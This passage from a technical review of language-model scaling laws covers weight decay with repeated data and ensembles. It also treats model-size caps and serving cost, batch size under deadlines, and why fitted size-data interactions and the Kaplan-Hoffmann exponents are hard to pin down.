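The runs discussed so far used the standard weight decay of 0.1 or none. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments with a decay of 1.0, the coefficient P fell by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. However, stronger decay raised the loss of single-pass runs at every compute budget, so it helps only when the developer repeats the data enough. The table shows the best configuration for each setting according to the four-parameter law, with the measured perplexity.

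| Unique tokens | Compute | Run with decay 0.1 | Perplexity | Run with decay 1.0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 350 million, 6 passes | 23.38 | 350 million, 6 passes | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 700 million, 5 passes | 22.91 | 550 million, 6 passes | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 10^19 | 3 billion, 2 passes | 23.13 | 1 billion, 6 passes | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 10^19 | 700 million, 5 passes | 18.52 | 830 million, 4 passes | 18.75 |
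| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 | 5 billion, 2 passes | 18.16 | 2.5 billion, 4 passes | 16.63 |

At the largest budgets, stronger weight decay allows a smaller model and more passes, and gives a much better result. The best number of passes also stays at six or four instead of falling as compute grows, so extra compute goes into a larger model. The advice to repeat data less as compute grows is therefore partly a consequence of weak regularization.

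The best weight decay depends on the compute budget and the amount of unique data. A decay of 3.0 cuts P by 97%, but it raises the irreducible loss in the fit from 1.84 to 2.79. A decay of 1.0 becomes the best of the four tested settings at about 10^18 operations with 100 million unique tokens, and at about 13 times that compute with 400 million.

Baron and colleagues turned this tuning into a rule. They searched for the best weight decay and learning rate at 110 combinations of unique data, model size and passes, and found that the best decay follows

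weight decay ∝ U^(−0.87) · N^0.40 · (1 + r)^0.66

Decay should increase by 58% when the number of passes doubles and by 32% when the model size doubles, but decrease by 45% when the amount of unique data doubles. In a test at 16 times the compute of the runs used for fitting, settings from this kind of rule did clearly better than fixed settings. Lovelace and colleagues kept the settings fixed in each set of runs.

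### If compute were unlimited

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) set no compute limit and asked how low the loss could go with 200 million unique tokens. With standard weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes tuned for each. The best loss was 3.75.

They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and passes together. The two largest models needed a decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, and eight passes. The two smaller ones, with 150 million and 300 million parameters, needed 16 passes and less decay. With these settings, larger models were always better:

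L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

Here N is in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters, the formula is already within 0.04 of its limit, so a larger model would gain almost nothing from this much text.

An ensemble can reach a lower loss than the predicted limit for a single model of any size, which is 3.43. Kim and colleagues trained several models of the same size on the same data, each with different random starting values and a different data order, and averaged their log-probabilities for the next token. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the limit. Averaging can reduce errors because independently trained models make partly different ones, while adding parameters to a single model makes memorization easier.

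The members of an ensemble should overfit slightly more than a model used alone. With more passes and less weight decay for each member, the predicted limit of the loss for ensembles of 300-million-parameter models fell from 3.34 to 3.27. If the size of the members also grows without limit, the predicted loss is 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much unique data to match that.

These limits are extrapolated from four model sizes, most of them tested with no more than five ensemble members. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth 3.75 times as much data. Training it took about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, given the 16 passes per member that their tuning rule sets. That is roughly 10,000 times as much compute as a compute-optimal single pass over the same text.

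An ensemble also takes more compute to run, but distilling it into a single model can avoid this. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text together, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained without generated text.

Xu and colleagues added another form of regularization to strong weight decay. At each step, their model predicts the next token once from the ordinary text and once from a copy with up to half of its tokens hidden at random, which makes it harder for the model to rely on memorized details. With 100 million unique tokens, this lowered the loss by 0.006 for the smallest model and by about 0.03 for the two largest. They estimate that the improvement is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data. Each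 step needs a second forward pass, so the method suits developers with spare compute.

Their tuned runs also give a joint law for the best loss at each model size and amount of unique data:

L = E + [ A · N^(−ρ) + B · U^(−ρ/(1+α)) ]^(α/ρ)

This formula has the same form as the Skaling law, but it uses unique tokens instead of processed ones and assumes a well-chosen number of passes. Fitted to smaller datasets, it predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the additive law. Larger models benefited more from additional unique data, as Videau and colleagues also found in single-pass training. However, the fitted irreducible loss is only 0.31, far below the usual estimates of nearly 2, so the formula is unreliable for very large datasets.

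### Ensembles on a finite budget

Training an ensemble of M models takes M times as much compute as training one, so the budget becomes C = 6 × N × U × (1 + r) × M. Baron and colleagues extended the overfitting law to include M and used it to choose N, r and M for 100 million unique tokens. In their setup, the recipe of Lovelace and colleagues reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 operations. With tuned settings and ensembles, the loss was 3.27 at that budget and below 3.20 at 10^20, and it kept falling as compute grew.

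Once loss starts to rise, more compute no longer helps a developer who can only enlarge the model or add passes, but it can still be used to train an ensemble. Kim and colleagues' results suggest making each model in the ensemble reasonably large before adding more, because even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would do worse than one very large model.

### What larger datasets might change

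Lovelace and colleagues fitted their penalty to runs that repeated data, with at most 800 million unique tokens and 500 million parameters. Kim and colleagues used up to 1.6 billion unique tokens, and Xu and Baron used up to 400 million. Large developers train on trillions of tokens, and formulas that give similar predictions for small runs can differ at that scale on whether to repeat data at all.

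For a model with 100 billion parameters and 1 trillion unique tokens, the constants from Lovelace and colleagues imply that going from one pass to four would reduce the loss from limited training by about 0.017. The one-parameter penalty for the extra passes is 0.007, so repetition would help, but under the four-parameter penalty of 0.071 it would raise the loss substantially. With a weight decay of 1.0, the four-parameter penalty is only 0.0002.

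The largest repeated run suggests that the steeper penalty overstates the harm from repetition. In that run, repetition raised the loss of Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model by 0.5%. The four-parameter law predicts an increase of about 1.8% with the constants from Lovelace and colleagues, and about 1% with constants fitted to Muennighoff's own experiments.

Some evidence also suggests that larger datasets can usefully be repeated more times. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves this for a type of linear regression, where the number of useful passes grows with the logarithm of the dataset size, and reports the same trend in language models. In Xu and colleagues' tuned runs, the best number of passes for a 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 16 with 100 million unique tokens to 32 with 400 million. Qin and colleagues' law implies instead that the limit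 on repetition falls as the corpus grows.

Strong weight decay may not help in every kind of training. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, extra weight decay did not help, but ensembling did. An ensemble of eight models trained on those 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% across three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens.

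## What if model size or training time is the limit?

The best model for a training budget may be too large for the device or service that will run it. Memory is the hardest limit. A billion parameters take 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or half a gigabyte at 4 bits, a precision developers often use on phones. *MobileMoE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory available to a phone app at about 5 gigabytes, which has to hold both the parameters and a record of the text the model is processing.

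A language model generates one token at a time and has to fetch its parameters from memory for each one, so a smaller model usually responds faster on the same hardware. A provider can often make a large model faster, but at a higher cost per token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) analyses this trade-off in detail. The total cost of serving users can also match or exceed the cost of training. Response time and serving cost both favour a model smaller than the compute-optimal size, which leaves compute for more training tokens.

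### A cap of 1 billion parameters

Suppose the developer with 10^21 operations cannot deploy a model with more than 1 billion parameters. At that size, the budget allows training on 167 billion tokens, compared with 60 billion for the uncapped optimum of 2.78 billion parameters. The corrected additive law predicts a loss of 2.338 with the cap and 2.306 without it, a difference of about 0.03. Without the cap, the developer could have reached 2.338 with about 30% less compute.

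Longer training can recover the difference. The 1-billion-parameter model would need 306 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.306, which takes 84% more compute than the original budget. But longer training does not reduce the part of the loss caused by limited model size, so under the same law, a model with fewer than about 410 million parameters, or 15% of the compute-optimal size, could never reach 2.306.

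A cap on model size also increases the need for data. If the developer has only the 60 billion unique tokens that the uncapped run would use, the capped run has to make 2.8 passes over them, for a total of 167 billion tokens. By the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, these are equivalent to about 161 billion fresh tokens.

### Adding the cost of serving

A developer without a fixed cap can calculate how small the model should be. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss that the finished model had to reach and minimized the compute for training and serving together:

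minimize 6 × N × D + 2 × N × Q, with L(N, D) fixed

Q is the number of tokens that the model will process for its users over its lifetime, at 2N operations each. Sardana and colleagues solved the problem numerically, but the additive law gives a simple condition for the best split:

αA · N^(−α) = βB · D^(−β) · (1 + Q / 3D)

If the model serves no tokens, this is the usual balance between model size and data. If it serves three times as many tokens as it trained on, the bracket equals 2. A 1% increase in model size then has to lower the loss by twice as much as a 1% increase in data, because the extra parameters also increase the compute needed for every served token.

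The table applies this condition to a target loss of 2.306, using the corrected constants. The last column compares each model with the 2.78-billion-parameter one when both serve the same number of tokens.

| Tokens served | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Lifetime compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.78 billion | 60 billion | 22 | 1.0 × 10^21 | – |
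| 100 billion | 1.88 billion | 95 billion | 50 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 7% |
| 1 trillion | 1.09 billion | 250 billion | 230 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 42% |
| 10 trillion | 710 million | 970 billion | 1,360 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 68% |

Sardana and colleagues used the original scaling-law constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, which understate the benefit of training a smaller model on more data. In one of their examples, a developer who expects to serve 2 trillion tokens replaces a 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter model of equal quality and saves 17% of lifetime compute. With the corrected constants, the same change saves about 28%. This is because the larger model needs far fewer training tokens under the corrected law, so serving makes up more of the total compute.

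The bottom row of the table is the least reliable. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They found that the loss kept falling even at 10,000 tokens per parameter, a ratio they tested only on the smallest model. But scaling laws fitted to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much the extra tokens would help. A very small model may therefore need more training than the table shows.

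The number of operations is also a poor measure of cost. When a model generates text, the processors may do useful arithmetic at only 1% of their maximum rate, compared with about 50% in training. If the hardware cost the same per hour, each operation would then cost about 50 times as much in generation as in training, and generating 20 billion tokens would be enough to justify the model in the 1-trillion row. For a 70-billion-parameter model serving 2 trillion tokens, Sardana and colleagues found that the standard split used only 1.3% more operations than the best one but cost 36% more.

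All of this depends on a forecast of demand. Zhao and Ren calculate the break-even volume by dividing the extra training compute by the compute saved on each served token. For the 1-billion-parameter model trained to a loss of 2.306, that is about 235 billion tokens, or nearly eight months at a billion tokens a day. They add that average demand is enough to calculate the expected saving, but the chance of breaking even depends on the whole distribution of possible demand.

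### Repeated sampling and sparse models

Later work also accounts for the number of answers a model generates per question. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave each model a serving budget of 2 × N × k, where N is the model's size and k is the number of answers. For a fixed budget, halving the model's size therefore doubles the number of answers. They extended the additive law with a term that falls as k grows, and fitted it to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters.

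The best models were much smaller than the standard split recommends. In one test, every model had a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 operations and the same serving budget. A 37-million-parameter model, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, could make 27 attempts per passage and found the missing word at least once in 49.9% of passages. The best model near the standard split had 455 million parameters, which allowed only about two attempts, and it succeeded on 27.3% of passages.

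This measure counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct. It suits work that a program can check, such as code with tests, but elsewhere the developer also needs a way to pick the right answer. Further training also weakens the case for very small models. Roberts and colleagues found that small models were still best after fine-tuning, but the recommended number of tokens per parameter was lower. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) likewise finds that a second stage of pretraining helps less when the first stage was longer.

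Chen and colleagues separated the limit on memory from the limit on compute per token. They used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks, called experts. All the parameters take up memory, but only the active ones add to the compute per token. Their scaling law includes the number of experts, and they minimized the loss it predicts under limits on training compute, compute per token and memory. With 5 gigabytes of memory, eight experts gave the lowest predicted loss. Their largest model has 5.3 billion parameters but uses 0.9 billion for each token, and its parameters fit in less than 3 gigabytes.

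If the developer capped the model at 1 billion parameters to keep response time low, they may be able to use spare memory to lower the loss. Chen and colleagues' study gives less guidance on how long to train, because they fitted their law to runs of up to 500 billion tokens but trained the final models on about 6 trillion. Developers of ordinary models can also keep N and D fixed and change the architecture to make serving more efficient, an option that *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) explores.

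### Processors and hours

A compute budget depends on both the number of processors and how long they run. If each processor sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^21 operations takes 29 days on one processor, one day on 29 processors, or one hour on about 700. But a developer can trade processors for hours only within limits.

Training has to happen in order, because each update starts from the parameters that the previous update produced, and within an update each layer needs the output of the layer before it. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated that, because of this, a three-month run on the hardware of the time would start to use processors less efficiently above about 10^28 operations and would be impossible above about 10^31.

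Extra processors can handle a larger batch, the set of tokens used for each update. Up to the critical batch size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates needed, as *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) explains. Beyond that size, the run needs more tokens to reach the same loss. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a model of a given size needs a minimum number of updates to reach a given loss, no matter how large the batch is, even with a tuned learning rate.

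*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of the critical batch size, 22.91 · D^0.47 tokens. For the capped run of 167 billion tokens, this gives a batch of 4.3 million tokens and about 39,000 updates, compared with about 22,500 for the uncapped run. Limiting model size therefore requires more updates, although each is quicker. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off during training. That study trained a 1-billion-parameter model to a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer updates by starting with small batches and enlarging them.

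At 10^21 operations, time is rarely the main problem. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) simulated update times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a batch of 4.2 million tokens. An update took 0.60 seconds on 128 H100 processors and 0.22 seconds on 1,024. At those speeds, the capped run would take about 6.6 hours on 128 processors and 2.4 hours on 1,024, so eight times as many processors shorten the run by a factor of only 2.7.

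### Repeated data under a deadline

Time becomes a tighter limit when data are scarce, because training then works best with many passes over the data and small batches. Min trained models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 0.333 billion to 3 billion unique tokens, tuning the batch size together with the number of passes. Small batches make the updates noisier, which probably helps prevent overfitting. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens, the best batch size was about 260,000 tokens, while rules based on single-pass training gave batches three to five times as large.

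Min also changed the training recipe, for example by packing documents into new sequences on every pass. With the improved recipe, the small batch reached a loss of 2.946 after 32 passes, or about 122,000 updates. A batch eight times as large reached its best loss, 3.030, after 28 passes and 13,000 updates. The developer can therefore use the larger batch to finish in about a ninth of the updates if a loss 0.08 higher is acceptable.

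The best choice depends on which resource is short:

- **Few processors, plenty of time:** the developer can process each batch in pieces and get the same result more slowly.
- **Many processors, little time:** larger batches are better, because each update covers more data.
- **Both limited:** the developer has to choose the batch size and the number of passes together.

More processors do not always help, even with a deadline. When Min allowed time for about 8,000 updates, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did best with a large batch on 64 processors. With time for 32,000, a smaller batch on 16 processors gave a lower loss. A larger batch is therefore not always the best use of idle processors. Training an ensemble is one alternative, since its members can train at the same time.

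Min extrapolated these results to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens. The best recipe would need 214 passes over the data and 340 million updates, which would take 6,144 processors about 22.6 years. Min presents this figure only as an illustration because the largest dataset in the experiments was more than 3,000 times smaller. The figure is also for training until the loss is within 0.001 of its minimum, so a developer who accepted a slightly higher loss could stop much earlier.

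### A law with training steps and batch size

The additive law cannot represent a deadline, because it treats D tokens in many small batches and D tokens in a few large ones as the same. In July 2026, Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, split D into the batch size in tokens, M, and the number of updates, S, so that D = M × S:

L(N, M, S) = E + A · N^(−α) + b · M^(−μ) + s · S^(−σ)

Here b, s, μ and σ are fitted constants. For a fixed D, the loss is lowest when

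M = (μb / σs)^(1/(μ+σ)) · D^(σ/(μ+σ))

With this batch size, the last two terms combine into a single power of D, and the formula becomes the additive law again. The best batch size grows with the amount of data but doesn't depend on model size. A fit to 246 runs gives a best batch size of M = 0.667 · D^0.566, close to an earlier rule that other researchers fitted directly to the best batch sizes in the same dataset. Schaipp obtained nearly the same rule from 68 of the runs, with two batch sizes for each combination of N and D.

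For the capped run, the rule gives a batch of about 1.5 million tokens and 111,000 updates, nearly three times as many updates as at the critical batch size. Schaipp also estimated that the largest batch that wastes no more than 5% of compute is about four times the smallest such batch. Doubling the batch to 3 million tokens would therefore waste little compute and halve the number of updates.

The law also shows what a deadline does to the split. If S cannot exceed some limit, the term s · S^(−σ) sets a floor that no number of processors can lower, just as a cap on N fixes the loss from limited model size. To spend the same compute in fewer updates, the developer has to increase N × M. The lowest loss then satisfies

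αA · N^(−α) = μb · M^(−μ)

so the model and the batch both grow. A binding deadline therefore favours a larger model trained on fewer tokens, while a high serving volume favours a smaller one.

That direction follows from the law's form, but the fitted constants are too unreliable to determine how much larger the model should be. They imply that the best model size grows as C^0.37 when time is unlimited, whereas the ordinary additive law fitted to runs from the same dataset gives C^0.67. The fit also puts the irreducible loss near zero, which is implausible for language. Schaipp advises against using the law to divide compute between N and D.

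Min's simulated timings also point in this direction. With a batch of 4.2 million tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 0.56 seconds per update on 32,768 processors, only about 2.5 times as long as the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,024. A developer with enough processors can train a much larger model without lengthening the run in proportion. A developer who also faces a cap on model size has to use larger batches or train on fewer tokens instead.

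## Why is the interaction between model size and data hard to measure?

Scaling experiments often vary model size and data together. If a developer trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter, a model twice as large gets twice as many tokens. The loss falls smoothly along the series, but the developer can't tell from these runs how much of the fall came from size and how much from data.

### Runs at a single ratio

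Substituting D = 20N into the additive law gives

L = E + A · N^(−α) + B · 20^(−β) · N^(−β)

If α and β are equal, the last two terms merge:

L = E + (A + B · 20^(−α)) · N^(−α)

The runs determine the sum in the brackets, but any A and B that give the same sum fit equally well. In real fits the exponents usually differ slightly, but this hardly helps to separate A from B. The table compares the corrected law for Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, which has exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, to two invented laws that have the same E but use 0.357 for both exponents.

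| Law | A | B | Loss of a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens | Same model on 200 billion tokens | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly limited by size | 869 | 844 | 2.530 | 2.430 | 0.9 |
| Corrected law | 482 | 2,085 | 2.530 | 2.328 | about 20 |
| Mostly limited by data | 290 | 2,531 | 2.530 | 2.231 | 435 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the three laws predict losses within 0.0002 of each other for every model from 100 million to 10 billion parameters. No experiment could tell them apart at that ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues, for instance, could read losses off the published plot only to within about 0.01. Yet for the same compute, the optimal model sizes under the two invented laws differ by a factor of 22. One small training run at a different ratio would distinguish these two laws, since their predicted losses for a 100-million-parameter model trained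 on 40 billion tokens differ by 0.53.

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues proved in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) that this weakness affects four common scaling laws. When the exponents differ, the loss curve bends very slightly, and the bend could in principle be used to separate the two terms. But the fit's condition number, which measures its instability, grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents, so halving the gap quadruples it. When the exponents were those published by Hoffmann and colleagues and all runs used one tokens-per-parameter ratio, the confidence interval for A was on the order of 10,000 times as wide as the interval for the combined coefficient.

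The combined coefficient is still enough to forecast a larger run at the same ratio. Videau and colleagues held out the 112 Farseer runs that used the most compute at each ratio. A separate curve for each ratio predicted their losses with an average error of 0.99%, compared with 2.34% for one additive law fitted across all ratios. A developer who has already chosen a ratio can therefore forecast from smaller runs at that ratio, but can't use those runs to choose the ratio.

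Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 language models with 5 million to 77 million parameters. One set of runs used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other crossed ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes. Fits to the narrow set matched their own runs more closely but predicted held-out runs worse, with a typical error of 0.237 compared with 0.156 for the grid. On Wikipedia text, additive laws fitted to the two sets gave a best model size that grows with compute C as C^0.36 and C^0.68. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be 12 or 110 times larger. Neither figure is reliable, because the irreducible loss in the grid's fit fell to zero, the lowest value the fitting program allowed.

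However, a full grid doesn't always predict better than several fixed ratios of data to model size. Kricheli and colleagues compared equal-sized subsets of both kinds, drawn from 984 fully trained public runs, and the grid-like subsets predicted better in only 47% of comparisons. The evidence against using a single ratio is therefore much stronger than the evidence for filling a whole grid.

### How small the interaction is

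Separating the size and data terms is only part of the problem. To measure their interaction, a researcher has to compare the benefit of a larger model at two amounts of data, which takes four runs:

I = [L(N₁, D₂) − L(N₂, D₂)] − [L(N₁, D₁) − L(N₂, D₁)]

Here N₂ is the larger model and D₂ is the larger amount of data. Under the additive law, I is zero. With the Skaling constants for Farseer, doubling the size of a 1-billion-parameter model lowers the loss by 0.033 at 20 billion tokens and by 0.043 at 200 billion, so I is only 0.010.

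This effect, about 0.01, is no larger than the usual scatter. The simulations in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used noise of 0.01 to 0.05 per run, a range chosen to match how far real runs fall from fitted curves. Even with noise of 0.01, the standard deviation of I is 0.02, twice the effect. Repeating the runs might not help much. Lovelace and colleagues' repeated runs differed by only about 0.002 in loss, so much of the scatter probably comes from uneven tuning or an imperfect formula.

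Spreading the four runs further apart makes the effect easier to see. For models with 100 million and 6.4 billion parameters, each trained on both 2 billion and 100 billion tokens in separate runs, the same constants give I = 0.11. But training the larger model on 100 billion tokens takes 97% of the compute for all four runs.

Extreme runs are also the most likely to go wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five outliers, each trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which is among the lowest ratios in the data. Some of these runs had losses up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute, and it is unclear why. Excluding them hides evidence about how large models behave with little data if the losses are genuine, but including them would create a false interaction if the runs failed.

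The Skaling law needs more varied runs than the additive law because it has to determine the outer power k as well. When α = β, its loss above E at a fixed ratio q = D/N is

(A + B · q^(−α))^k · N^(−αk)

A series at one ratio gives the product αk and one coefficient. A second ratio adds another coefficient, but these three quantities can't determine the four unknowns A, B, α and k, so the developer needs at least three well-separated ratios.

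The outer power k also trades off against the irreducible loss E. When k is below 1, the loss flattens more slowly, and a fit can compensate by lowering E. On Farseer, E falls from 0.45 in the additive fit to 0.03 in the Skaling fit. Videau and colleagues don't conclude from this that language has almost no irreducible loss, since none of their runs come close enough to the irreducible loss to show its value.

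### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

When compute C increases a thousandfold, the model becomes 155 times larger under Kaplan and colleagues' rule (C^0.73) and 32 times larger under Hoffmann and colleagues' (roughly C^0.5). Two groups explained most of this gap in 2024.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, focused on the count. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers a model works with. These make up much of a small model but little of a large one. Pearce and Song approximate the total as

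N_total = N + 47,491 · N^(1/3)

where N is the count without embeddings. A model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has 5.7 million in total, and one with 10 million has about 20 million. What Kaplan and colleagues would record as tenfold growth is therefore only 3.5-fold growth in the whole model. At 1.58 billion, the embeddings add only about 3%.

To test this explanation, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' law to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. When they analysed the curves, counting parameters and compute as Kaplan did, they got an exponent close to 0.73. They recommend that scaling studies use total parameters and total compute.

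Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained real models instead. They started with a close copy of Kaplan's set-up and corrected one thing at a time. Before any corrections, they got a result near C^0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had also found before adjusting theirs to C^0.73.

| Set-up | Exponent for best model size | Model growth for 1,000 times more compute |
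|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | about 0.88 | 440-fold |
| Also counts the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 125-fold |
| Also corrects the warm-up | 0.603 | 64-fold |
| Also tunes the optimizer for each scale | 0.518 | 36-fold |

The last layer turns the model's internal values into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and like the embeddings, it takes up a larger share of a small model. Warm-up is the opening stage of training, in which the learning rate rises to its maximum. In the Kaplan set-up, it lasted about 1.57 billion tokens for every model size, so a 50-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would finish training before warm-up ended. At a small compute budget, a long warm-up hurts the larger models most because they get the fewest tokens, so the best size looks too small. This effect fades at larger budgets, so the best size appears to grow too quickly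 as the budget increases.

Correcting the compute count accounted for about half of the exponent's drop from 0.88 to 0.518, and correcting warm-up and tuning accounted for about a quarter each, although making the corrections in another order might divide the drop differently. The final exponent agrees with Hoffmann's. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the discrepancy came from how the learning rate decays during training, but Porian and colleagues reached 0.518 without any decay. The errors Porian and colleagues found changed the exponent instead of raising every loss equally, because they all varied with the size or length of the run.

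### Fitting programs that stop too early

The fitted constants can be wrong even when the training runs are good. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. Averaging shouldn't change which constants fit best, but it made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding those constants.

The same fault affected Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of uncertainty. When they refitted the law to resampled sets of runs, the constants barely moved from their starting values, so the interval for the model-size exponent was only 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had a little over 400. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added a further error, raising the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

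Czech and colleagues show why this kind of fit is fragile. In one noise-free example, the fitting error was 3.5 × 10^11 times more sensitive to parameter changes in the steepest direction than in the flattest. The flattest directions were almost entirely changes in A and B, so a fitting program can settle the exponents and stop while A and B are still wrong.

Their remedy, variable projection, searches over α and β only. For each pair of exponents, ordinary linear regression gives the best E, A and B directly. This reduces the imbalance in the example from 3.5 × 10^11 to about 11. Variable projection makes the calculation reliable, but it can't recover information missing from the runs, so even a perfect fit can't distinguish between three laws that agree at every measured point.

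### Bias in fixed-compute curves

Many developers avoid fitting the whole law and use Hoffmann and colleagues' second method, which estimates the best model size at each of several compute budgets. They fit a parabola to the losses at each budget and take its lowest point. Meta used these curves, called IsoFLOP curves, to plan Llama 3.

Czech and colleagues found three ways this method can miss the minimum even when the losses contain no noise:

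- **Unequal exponents.** The true curve is then steeper on one side, which shifts the lowest point of the parabola. With Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents, the error in the recommended number of tokens was 0.3% when model sizes ranged from half to twice the best size, and 5.1% when they ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times. With one exponent three times the other, the wider range gave an error of 23%.
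- **Off-centre sizes.** If the tested sizes are all too large or too small by the same factor at every budget, the recommended size is wrong by a constant factor. A wider range of sizes reduces this error, although it makes the previous one worse.
- **Drifting sizes.** If the tested sizes move further from the best size as compute grows, the growth exponent is wrong too, and the error increases with every step beyond the measured runs.

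Czech and colleagues recovered the data points from the published Llama 3 plot and extrapolated both the parabola method and a direct fit of the additive law to the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used for Llama 3's largest model. The parabolas gave about 60% more tokens than the direct fit, and therefore a model about 0.6 times as large. If the direct fit is right, using the parabolas' allocation would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million.

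That figure assumes the additive law is correct. Videau and colleagues measured an interaction on Farseer, so it is safer to read the figure as the size of the disagreement between the two methods. The explanation for the disagreement is still convincing, because the parabolas and the direct fit almost agreed once Czech and colleagues removed off-centre points and budgets with nearly flat curves.

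### What uncertain exponents mean for model size

The best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so uncertainty in α and β makes the best size for the next model uncertain too. For the Compute-Data law, Qin and colleagues estimate α at 0.283 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.37) and β at 0.435 (0.40 to 0.47). The table shows what these values imply for a thousandfold rise in compute when fresh data are plentiful.

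| Values used | Exponent for best model size | Model growth | Token growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 0.606 | 66-fold | 15-fold |
| α = 0.37, β = 0.40 | 0.519 | 36-fold | 28-fold |
| α = 0.22, β = 0.47 | 0.681 | 111-fold | 9-fold |

If the smaller run was best at 20 tokens per parameter, the larger one should use anywhere from 15 down to about 1.6.

These corner values ignore the correlation between the estimates of α and β. If both estimates tend to be too high or too low together, their errors partly cancel. The range of growth is about 42- to 104-fold if the errors are independent and roughly normal, and about 48- to 89-fold if they have a perfect positive correlation. If one estimate tends to be high when the other is low, the range stays close to the corner values. Qin and colleagues refitted the law to 200 resampled sets of runs, so the proper method is to calculate β/(α+β)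 for each refit and take the interval of the results.

A planner who chose 66-fold growth when the right figure was 36 or 111 would get the model size wrong by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8. If the starting size is right, this error wastes only about a tenth of the compute, because the loss is flat near its minimum.

Resampling also can't measure the effect of a different set-up. The 95% interval from the corrected fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs is about 27- to 44-fold growth, which barely overlaps with the interval from Qin and colleagues' experiments. Differences in text, models and training recipes between studies can matter as much as the uncertainty within either one.

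### What else changes between runs

**Learning rate, schedule and batch size.** Poor tuning can hide an interaction or create one. In the example above, I is only 0.010, so tuning that raised the loss of the larger model with more data by 0.01 would make the interaction disappear. Videau and colleagues reduced this risk by setting the learning rate and batch size from rules that depend on N and D. Hoffmann and colleagues said only that they chose batch sizes by "well-tested heuristics".

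Schaipp fitted the law that uses batch size and number of updates to two collections of runs and got quite different values for E, A and α. One possible reason is that the larger models in one collection used a different optimizer setting. The apparent effect of model size would then include the effect of that setting.

**Data quality.** Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of web text that had been filtered, deduplicated or rewritten in different ways. At the compute used for Llama 3.1's largest model, the predicted best model size varied up to 14-fold between datasets, and the predicted best number of tokens per parameter varied up to 182-fold. Adding a filter for offensive content lowered the exponent relating the best model size to compute from 0.477 to 0.299. With a thousand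 times more compute, the best model size would then grow 8-fold instead of 27-fold.

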